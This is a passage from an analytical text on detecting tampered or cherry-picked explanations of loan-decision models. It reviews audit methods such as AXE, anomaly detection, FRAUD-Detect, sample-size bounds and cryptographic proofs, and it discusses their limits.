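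The reverse mistake is just as easy. A model that refused part-time workers and ignored gender would have approved the full-time woman and made the same decisions about the other nine applicants. Gender would then correctly predict nine of the ten decisions. Rawal and colleagues therefore overstated the case in 2026 when they wrote that AXE "can determine when protected attributes are used to make predictions". A high score for gender may still concern a regulator, since it shows that men and women receive different decisions, but it does not show how the model produces the difference.

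An auditor can start to separate the features' effects by looking at the people for whom the features disagree. The full-time woman is the only such person in the table, and her refusal suggests that the decision depended on gender. With thousands of records, there may be hundreds of such people. But if two features match in every record, the auditor can't separate their effects, however many records there are.

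### What a low or high AXE score means

A low AXE score doesn't prove tampering. AXE finds neighbours using only the features listed in the explanation, so they may differ greatly from the applicant in everything else. Suppose a model uses years in the job for people on low incomes and debts for everyone else. The correct explanation for a low-income applicant would list years in the job. But many people with similar job histories have high incomes, and the model's decisions about them depended on debts, so the correct explanation could score poorly.

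A high AXE score also doesn't rule out an explanation that holds only at one point. In the earlier model whose score depended only on debts, the tangent and the wide line both give weight to debts and would receive the same AXE score, but only the wide line was accurate for a cut to 40%. AXE ignores the size and direction of the weights, and an applicant needs both to plan a change.

Rawal and colleagues call AXE "invulnerable to this attack", meaning tampering with the model's behaviour away from real data. They are right, because AXE's score doesn't use that behaviour, so even a supplier who knows the test gains nothing by changing it. The protection depends on the auditor obtaining genuine records and decisions. The experiments did not include a supplier who had designed explanations to score well on AXE, so they don't show how well it resists other kinds of tampering.

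### Comparing behaviour on perturbations and real records

An auditor who can query the model can instead test whether it treats perturbations and real records alike. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) does this with conditional anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that are unusual given the input. For example, a refusal is unusual if the model approved nearly all similar applicants, even though refusals in general are not.

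The auditor first submits a set of real records and stores the decisions. For any further input, the software finds the $k$ nearest stored records and separates those with the same decision from those with the other one. If $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$ are the typical distances to the two groups, the score is

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose the model approves a perturbation. If its approved neighbours lie at a distance of 3 and its refused neighbours at a distance of 1, the score is 0.25, which is suspicious. If no neighbour has the same decision, the software treats $d_{\text{same}}$ as infinite and the score is zero.

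The auditor then scores some real records held back from the first step, along with the perturbations that LIME or SHAP generates around them. The test statistic is the area between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores. For scores between 0 and 1, this area equals the average score of the real records minus that of the perturbations. A large difference suggests that the model follows a different rule for perturbations than for real records.

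| Dataset | LIME, honest model | LIME, tampered | SHAP, honest model | SHAP, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

Carmichael and Scheirer report that the test caught every tampered model without a false alarm if the threshold lay between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP, or between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. The SHAP range leaves ample room for error, but the LIME range is narrow because an honest COMPAS model and a tampered crime model differ by only 0.01 on the test. The researchers found both ranges by comparing honest and tampered models, whereas an auditor has only one model and does not know whether it has been tampered with.

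Testing LIME explanations for tampering is difficult because LIME's perturbations tend to lie further from real records than SHAP's do. As a result, even a model that hasn't been tampered with often gives different results for them than for the nearest real records.

The test needs fairly little data. Its model of normal behaviour hardly got worse when the researchers used only 10% of the COMPAS records, and the result stabilised after about 1,000 perturbations. But realistic records can be hard to collect, and a supplier may charge for queries.

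### Repairing an explanation

Carmichael and Scheirer use the same scores to improve explanations. They discard perturbations with unusually low scores, draw replacements until enough remain, and then run LIME or SHAP as usual. They measured how well the resulting ranking matched the features the model used. For LIME on a COMPAS model with two advertised features, the match was 0.31 for the honest model, 0.10 for the tampered one, and 0.31 for the tampered one after the repair. For SHAP, the match fell less, from 0.29 to 0.24, and recovered only partly, to 0.26.

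Other researchers make the perturbations more realistic from the start. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes a version of SHAP that samples from a local neighbourhood and a version of LIME that obeys limits set by the user. An auditor can also compare LIME's explanations with and without such limits, since a large difference may expose a discriminatory model. Carmichael and Scheirer object that experts must write the limits by hand and that the method needs discrete data.

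Conditional anomaly detection is better than AXE at distinguishing tampering from explanations that hold only at a single point, because it examines the model instead of the explanation. Narrowing LIME's kernel reweights the perturbations without changing them, so it cannot trigger an alarm. However, a model that hasn't been tampered with can trigger one if it behaves erratically away from real data. The absence of an alarm also doesn't show how far from that point an explanation holds.

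Carmichael and Scheirer assumed that the supplier did not know which explanation method the auditor would use or when the audit would happen. They did not test the detector against a supplier who built a model with it in mind, or one who tampered irregularly. Their results therefore show that the detector works against a known kind of tampering, but not whether it would work against a supplier who adapts.

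### Multiplying LIME and SHAP

Combining several explanation methods may make tampering harder if an attack targets only one of them. Baniecki and Biecek describe an early defence for images that averages the maps from several methods. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to tabular data by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value.

Chauhan and colleagues chose these two methods because LIME and SHAP fail differently. The tampered models contain a detector that separates perturbations from real records, and its accuracy determines how well the tampering works. They measured that accuracy by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. LIME's explanations held up until an F1 of about 0.75 and then failed abruptly, while SHAP's began to fail at about 0.5 but worsened more gradually. The product's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until an F1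 of about 0.75, then declined gradually.

These results come from COMPAS alone. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build a detector aimed at the combined method, so the comparison with LIME and SHAP is uneven. It does not show how the combined method would perform against a supplier who knew it was being used.

They also did not check whether the combined explanations work for honest models, and there is reason to doubt that they do. They describe SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but the values can be negative. If LIME gives a long job history −0.06 and SHAP gives it −0.05, the product is +0.003. The feature then counts towards refusal in the combined list, although it counts against refusal in both original lists. An auditor could use the product to rank features by size but should take the direction of each feature's effect from the original lists.

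SHLIME only produces another explanation, so it cannot identify tampering by itself. Disagreement between LIME and SHAP, the two methods it combines, would also be weak evidence, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares measure different things and can disagree without any tampering.

### Comparing fidelity between groups

Fairwashing with a surrogate of the whole model may instead show up as low fidelity for particular groups, as Aïvodji and colleagues suggested. They also showed that high overall fidelity can hide it. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) built a test on this idea, called FRAUD-Detect, in *Washing The Unwashable*. The people who complain give the auditor their records and the decisions they received. The auditor then submits the records to the supplier's surrogate and needs no access to the black-box model.

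The earlier surrogate copied a bank's model except that it approved 40 more women. Of the applicants the model refused, the surrogate approved none of the men and 40 of the 280 women, or 14.3%.

FRAUD-Detect calculates four rates for each group: how often the surrogate approves and refuses the people whom the model approved, and how often it approves and refuses those whom the model refused. It then measures the difference between the groups by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

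$$C_{KL} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the four rates for the first and second group. The test reports fairwashing if the result exceeds a chosen threshold. With men as the first group, the bank's surrogate gets 0.15. With women first, the result is infinite, because the surrogate makes an error for women that it never makes for men. An auditor should therefore fix the order of the groups beforehand or look at both results.

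### How much unfairness an honest surrogate hides

An honest surrogate can also look fairer than the model. Suppose it approves a share $T$ of the people whom the model approved and a share $F$ of those whom the model refused, with the same shares in both groups. If the model approves a proportion $p$ of a group, the surrogate approves

$$Tp + F(1-p) = F + (T-F)\,p$$

The surrogate's gap between the two groups is then $T - F$ times the model's gap. With $T$ at 0.95 and $F$ at 0.05, a gap of 16 percentage points shrinks to 14.4. Shamsabadi and colleagues use this result to argue that no one can eliminate fairwashing while the model is unfair and the surrogate is imperfect. They treat a difference in $T$ or $F$ between the groups as the sign of deliberate fairwashing.

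They tested this on COMPAS, census and bank marketing data, using four kinds of black-box model and two kinds of surrogate. The divergence rose as the surrogates hid more unfairness. For instance, when decision trees that explained a random forest on COMPAS showed half as large a gap between groups, the divergence was four times as high.

A difference between groups can arise without tampering. A surrogate often fits a small group worse because it had fewer examples to learn from. The divergence does not show the direction of the errors, so the auditor should look at the rates. Errors that make the disadvantaged group appear better treated than it is are more suspicious than errors in the other direction, though honest training can produce either.

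Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested their method against a supplier who knows about it, unlike in the other experiments. They calculated how fair a surrogate could look while staying faithful to the model and below the threshold. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 still allowed a surrogate with no gap. At 0.1, the smallest possible gap was 0.107, so a supplier could still conceal half of the unfairness in this case, although the researchers call the test robust. Lowering the threshold further would catch more fairwashing but also flag more honest surrogates.

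The test works better for surrogates of whole models than for a letter to one applicant, because a single local explanation rarely covers many real people from each group. If it covered 20 refused women and the surrogate wrongly approved 14.3% of such women, the auditor would expect about three errors, but would find none about 5% of the time.

### Telling tampering from honest misfit

An auditor can learn more by comparing synthetic and real cases at the same distance from the explained input. Suppose the woman with debts of 52% receives a letter saying that the bank refuses people with debts above 45%. Without tampering, an explanation fitted at one point would usually be right about similar cases, real or synthetic, and wrong about distant ones. If the model has been built to use gender only on real applicants, the rule may match its decisions on synthetic applicants at every distance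 but fail on real people nearby. In the table, the bank approved a man with debts of 55%, and the rule gives the right decision for only five of the ten applicants.

That man's record alone does not prove tampering, because a surrogate might have left gender out even if nobody tampered with the model. The auditor can submit a copy of the woman's record with only the gender changed. A model that decides by gender and has not been tampered with would approve the copy. If the model rejects it, even though the bank approved real men with debts of 46% and 55%, the model treats synthetic records differently from real ones.

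Even this conflict could have an innocent cause. The model might use working hours and ignore gender, so changing the gender would do nothing. It might also behave unpredictably on unusual combinations of values. The auditor should repeat the check with many applicants and with any features that could stand in for gender. A consistent pattern would be good evidence that the explanation does not describe real decisions, but it would not show that anyone intended this.

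Intent is especially hard to detect when the supplier has only selected among genuine explanations. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied explanations that tell applicants what change would have reversed a decision. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the procedure the supplier was supposed to follow. In one of their examples, the supplier had stated a preference for explanations with fewer changes, but it told a woman that she needed a higher income and two more years of work, although changing only her gender would also have reversed the refusal.

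Hinns and colleagues considered auditors with full, partial or no access to the procedure. Even with full access, auditors often could not statistically distinguish cherry-picked explanations from others by the number of features changed, the size of the changes or the realism of the result. Honest explanations already differed from one another on these measures by more than the shift that cherry-picking caused. Reproducing one reported explanation also does not show that the supplier disclosed the others fairly.

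They therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than trying to detect manipulation afterwards. Their experiments did not cover LIME or SHAP, but the same reasoning applies to an explanation that depends on a kernel width and a random sample. If the bank must fix its method, settings and random seed before seeing any results, an auditor with access to the model can rerun the software and compare the lists. A different list would show that the bank did not follow its procedure, and the auditor would not have to prove why.

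## What an auditor can establish from decisions and explanations alone

Most people who receive explanations have no access to the bank's model, so they cannot rerun it. Refused applicants, or a charity acting for them, can only pool the applicants' records, decisions and letters. Whether this is enough to check the letters depends mainly on how many other applicants each letter covers.

### Checking letters against pooled decisions

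*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* treats the check as an estimation problem. The auditor receives $n$ records drawn at random from the population, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. Each explanation must include the region where its simple classifier applies. The bank's letter does not include this region, so the bank would have to add it before any audit could start.

The local loss is an explanation's error rate on the real cases in its region. The explainer's locality, $\lambda$, is the smallest local mass (share of real cases in the region) of any of its explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg combine the local losses into one score for the whole set of explanations, the explainability loss:

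$$L_\gamma(E, f) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\bigl[L(E, f, x) \ge \gamma\bigr]$$

Here $E$ is the explainer, $f$ the model, $\mu$ the distribution of real cases, $L(E,f,x)$ the local loss at $x$, and $\gamma$ the error rate at which a letter becomes unacceptable. With $\gamma = 0.1$, an explainability loss of 0.2 means that a fifth of the letters are wrong about at least 10% of the people they cover. An average would not distinguish slightly inaccurate letters for everyone from entirely false letters for one applicant in twenty.

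The auditor's estimate counts as accurate if it lies between $L_{\gamma(1+\epsilon_1)} - \epsilon_2$ and $L_{\gamma(1-\epsilon_1)} + \epsilon_2$. The tolerance $\epsilon_1$ allows the auditor to misjudge letters with error rates close to the threshold $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_1$ are both 0.1, these are letters with error rates between 9% and 11%. The tolerance $\epsilon_2$ is the error allowed in the reported share of bad letters, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the estimate is inaccurate.

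### How many records are enough

The paper's auditing method is simple:

1. Split the records into a set whose letters the auditor will check and a set to check them against.
2. For each letter in the first set, find the records from the second set that fall in its region, and skip the letter if there are too few.
3. Calculate how often the letter's classifier disagrees with the model on those records.
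4. Report the share of checked letters for which this rate exceeds $\gamma$.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the method needs at most about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2 \epsilon_1^2}$$

records. The first term is the number of letters to check. The second comes from measuring each letter's error rate to within $\gamma\epsilon_1$, which takes about $1/(\gamma\epsilon_1)^2$ records inside the region, when as few as one record in $1/\lambda$ may fall there. With $\gamma = \epsilon_1 = 0.1$, it grows as follows:

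| Locality | Records needed to expect one in the region | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 million |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| $3^{-19}$ | 1.2 billion | 12 trillion |

The last row is the limit that the theorem about concentric spheres sets for reasonably accurate linear explanations with twenty features.

Constants and logarithms add to these figures. The formula in the proof gives about 108 million records at a locality of 0.01, with $\epsilon_2 = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Much of that comes from a conservative step in the proof. The method itself uses about 52,000 records per region, and 5.4 million records in total would almost certainly supply them, though that is still more applicants than most banks see.

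The number of features does not appear in the bound and matters only because regions tend to shrink as features are added. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that explanations with broad regions can be auditable for tabular data with few features.

The guarantee also holds only if every region has a local mass of at least $\lambda$. A bank could attach tiny regions to only the letters it wanted to protect. The method would skip these letters and leave them out of the reported share, so an auditor should always state how many letters the method skipped.

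### Why a cleverer method would not help much

The paper's other main theorem concerns every possible auditing method. For any method, there is a model and an explainer with locality $\lambda$ for which the estimate is inaccurate with a probability of at least 1/3 if

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\max(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2)\;\lambda^{\,1 - c_1 \max(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2)}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed constants. For small tolerances the exponent is close to 1, so the number of records must grow roughly as $1/\lambda$. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48, $\gamma$ to be below 1/3 and $\lambda$ to be below $\epsilon_2^2$. It holds for almost any population with a continuous feature, and even for very simple explanations that give one decision for everyone in a box.

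A small example shows the idea behind the proof. At one bank, half the letters have an error rate of 5% and the other half 15%. At another, every letter has an error rate of 10%. If the auditor tolerates error rates up to 12%, half of the first bank's letters are unacceptable and all of the second bank's are acceptable. But an auditor who finds only one other applicant in each region will see a disagreement in 10% of regions at both banks. With two other applicants per region, the auditor could start to tell the banks apart, because both applicants would contradict the letter in 1.25% of regions at the first bank and 1% at the second. The proof uses longer lists of error rates, which an auditor cannot tell apart until some region contains more records.

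The theorem shows how the difficulty grows, but its constants are weak. With both tolerances at 0.02, the constants in the proof guarantee failure only up to 44 records at a locality of 0.0001, and up to about 795,000 at $3^{-19}$. The theorems do not rule out a useful audit of a loan table with broad regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's conclusion that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee trust in it therefore does not follow for such a table.

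### What a passed audit leaves open

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call a passed audit "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for trust. An explanation can match every decision and still give the wrong reason, as in the earlier case of two features that always coincide. If a bank refuses every woman and the region a letter covers contains only women, the letter can pass the audit without mentioning gender.

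Failing the check is more informative than passing it, because a letter that is wrong about many of the people in its stated region does not describe the model there, whatever the reason for the mismatch.

### Checking identical explanations

An earlier approach avoids regions defined by distance. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, by Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, treats an explanation as a property that several cases can share, and measures two things:

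- Consistency is the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same decision.
- Sufficiency is the probability that another case to which the explanation applies gets the same decision, even if that case received a different explanation.

Consistency and sufficiency have both been calculated for Anchors, a method that explains a decision with a rule that most matching cases should obey. In US census data, Anchors gave the same rule to 2,364 people, all with a predicted income of at most $50,000, so the rule's consistency was 1. The rule also applied to 5,074 people who received different explanations. Of all 7,438 people it covered, 7,049 had that prediction, a sufficiency of 0.95. A stricter setting produced a rule with a sufficiency of 0.98, but it covered only 1,690 people.

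To estimate either measure, the auditor compares each record with the others that share its explanation, or to which the explanation applies. An explanation with no other matching record scores zero. The number of records required therefore depends on the number of distinct explanations, which plays much the same role here as $1/\lambda$ does for regions. For a mean squared error of $\epsilon$, it is enough to have

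$$n \ge (\text{number of distinct explanations}) \times \frac{12}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{3}{\epsilon}$$

A decision tree with 2,048 leaves has 2,048 explanations, so by this formula a squared error of 0.01 would take 14 million records. In an experiment with such a tree, whose true scores were 1, the estimate reached 0.9 with 4,300 records, which is a squared error of 0.01. The formula can therefore greatly overestimate how many records are needed.

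An auditor cannot check consistency if no explanation repeats. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that two explainers can give identical explanations on every finite sample even when one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. Exact SHAP values have perfect consistency in theory, because they add up to the prediction, but two people rarely receive exactly the same values. On the census data, the estimated consistency of SHAP was 0.02 for the original values and 0.95 after heavy rounding.

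An auditor also needs a baseline to interpret a high consistency score. If a bank approves 90% of applicants and sends everyone the same letter, the consistency is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$.

### Queries, weights and training data

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see a third-party auditor with more access as the only way forward for complex models, but they do not specify what access that auditor would need.

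If the auditor can query the model freely, a standard bound shows that 738 random cases from a letter's region are enough to measure its local loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. The cases should be real, but the auditor no longer needs to know what the bank decided about them. If the region contains no real records, the auditor can only use synthetic ones, which a tampered model may treat differently.

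An auditor who has the model's weights can run it in private and may be able to prove things about it. *Verified SHAP* (2026), for instance, is about provable bounds on a neural network's exact Shapley values. Proven limits on the model's complexity would be even more useful to readers. Günther and colleagues showed that counterfactual explanations, like gradients, rule out nothing about a differentiable model's other outputs unless the reader knows more about the model. For counterfactuals, a limit on the model's steepness is enough to rule some outputs out. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying such facts with the explanation, and an auditor with the weights could vouch for them.

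An auditor who knows every decision a model would make still doesn't know where real cases lie. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies how many records it takes to estimate the average decision in the neighbourhood of each case, a task that includes auditing explanations like those of Anchors. When there are many small, separate neighbourhoods, that number can be very large, even if the auditor already knows all the model's decisions.

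Training data can supply the missing information if the bank hands over all of it. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) considers a company that discloses only a subset, chosen to make its model look fair. The bank in an earlier example approved 300 of 500 men and 220 of 500 women. It could send the auditor 120 approvals and 80 refusals from each group. Every record would be genuine, but both groups would appear to have a 60% approval rate, which would hide the actual gap of 16 percentage points.

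### Answers meant only for the auditor

Queries and data help an auditor only if they concern the model that customers face. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance, so a platform could switch to a more lenient model for the audit and switch back afterwards. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta reportedly then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

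A bank may need to give very few false answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor submits applications for 200 men and 200 women, and the gap in approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. Changing two answers brings the bank within the limit.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the bank which answers the auditor will read. The bank first decides a much larger set of cases than the auditor will read and commits to the results. The auditor then retrieves a random sample through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries someone looks up. One lookup takes about a millisecond in a database that can hold a million yes/no answers. The auditor also includes a few cases whose true decisions it already knows, for example because someone submitted them as an ordinary customer.

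With five such cases, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the auditor would catch the two false answers above only 2% of the time. If the bank must decide on 2,000 cases without knowing which 400 the auditor will read, the paper's formula gives 220 false answers as enough for a 95% chance of passing, which raises the detection rate to 37%. However, the formula doesn't give the smallest number that would be enough. If about half of each group is approved, I estimate that the bank would need only about 84 false answers, and the detection rate would be about 16%. The protocol helps, but less than the formula suggests, and it was designed for decisions rather than explanations.

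### Proof that the stated procedure was run

Cryptography can also tie an explanation to one particular model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine two tools. A commitment is a short string that binds the bank to its model's weights without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the applicant that a calculation with those weights was correct, again without revealing them. For a LIME explanation, the procedure is as follows:

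1. The bank publishes commitments to its weights and to a secret random number. It also commits to LIME's settings or makes them public.
2. The applicant submits a record and another random number. The two numbers together determine the perturbations, so neither side can choose them.
3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that covers the perturbations, their weights, the model's outputs and the regression.
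4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitments.

Because repeating the regression inside the proof would be slow, the bank supplies a lower bound on the error of any solution and proves that its own solution's error is close to that bound.

The second step prevents a firm from running LIME ten times and sending the most convenient list, as described earlier. The commitments prevent the bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, as long as every applicant and the auditor check against the same published string.

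Generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Each proof was at most 13 kilobytes and took about 0.12 seconds to check. For a version that explains the nearest point on the decision boundary, the average time to generate a proof rose from 1.17 to 4.85 minutes. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 applicants would take about eight days on one server. These times are for very small models, with fewer than 1,000 weights in each neural network and five or six trees in each random forest. The explanations used 300 perturbations, while LIME's default is 5,000.

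A valid proof shows that the bank ran the stated procedure on the committed model. The explanation may still hold only at a single point, and the bank may have tried many kernel widths before committing to one. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect a model trained to produce harmless explanations for biased decisions, and they point to proofs of training as the remedy.

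*ZKBoost* (2026) develops such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method for building ensembles of decision trees. The proof shows that the committed model results from running the stated training algorithm on a committed dataset, so it would expose a bank that added a hidden rule after training. Someone would still have to check the data to catch a bank that put invented records into the dataset to teach the model to behave differently on synthetic inputs.

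### Cherry-picking at three levels of access

The study of cherry-picked counterfactual explanations by Hinns and colleagues shows that what an auditor can establish depends heavily on the details they receive. In their experiments with census data, a supplier generated several explanations per person and avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

With full access, the auditor has the code, settings, random seeds and the supplier's stated rule for choosing explanations. When the supplier claimed to report the explanation closest to the person's record, rerunning the code produced closer ones and exposed the selection. When the stated rule was to change as few features as possible, many explanations tied under the rule. Rerunning the code found no discrepancies for the first ten people and eight for the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten people at random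 would miss the selection 43% of the time, and would need to check 36 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

An auditor with partial access lacks some of these details. Hinns and colleagues varied the random seeds and compared 100 pairs of runs in which one run avoided the sensitive features and the other did not. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided them changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by the usual standard. An auditor who does not know the seeds can hardly tell whether such a run was deliberately selected or came up by chance.

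An auditor who sees only the explanations will find it practically impossible to detect misleading ones. If any model and any method might have produced them, every explanation is possible, and the auditor cannot rule out that a better one existed. Detection can be possible when the auditor knows the model is simple. For example, if a bank says its model is linear, but its explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men, the explanations cannot all come from that model.

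Even an auditor with full access can be misled, because the supplier may choose its rule for selecting explanations after seeing them. In one example, a bank has refused a woman with a temporary job. If the rule is to change the fewest attributes, the explanation is that the bank would have accepted her if she were a man with €3,000 more income. If the rule is to minimise distance, the explanation is that it would have accepted her if she had a permanent job and €1,000 more income and were a year older. Both rules are reasonable, so a bank that announces the second one afterwards can leave out gender and still pass a check that it followed its stated rule. The auditor can exclude this only with evidence that the bank fixed its rule beforehand, such as a dated commitment.
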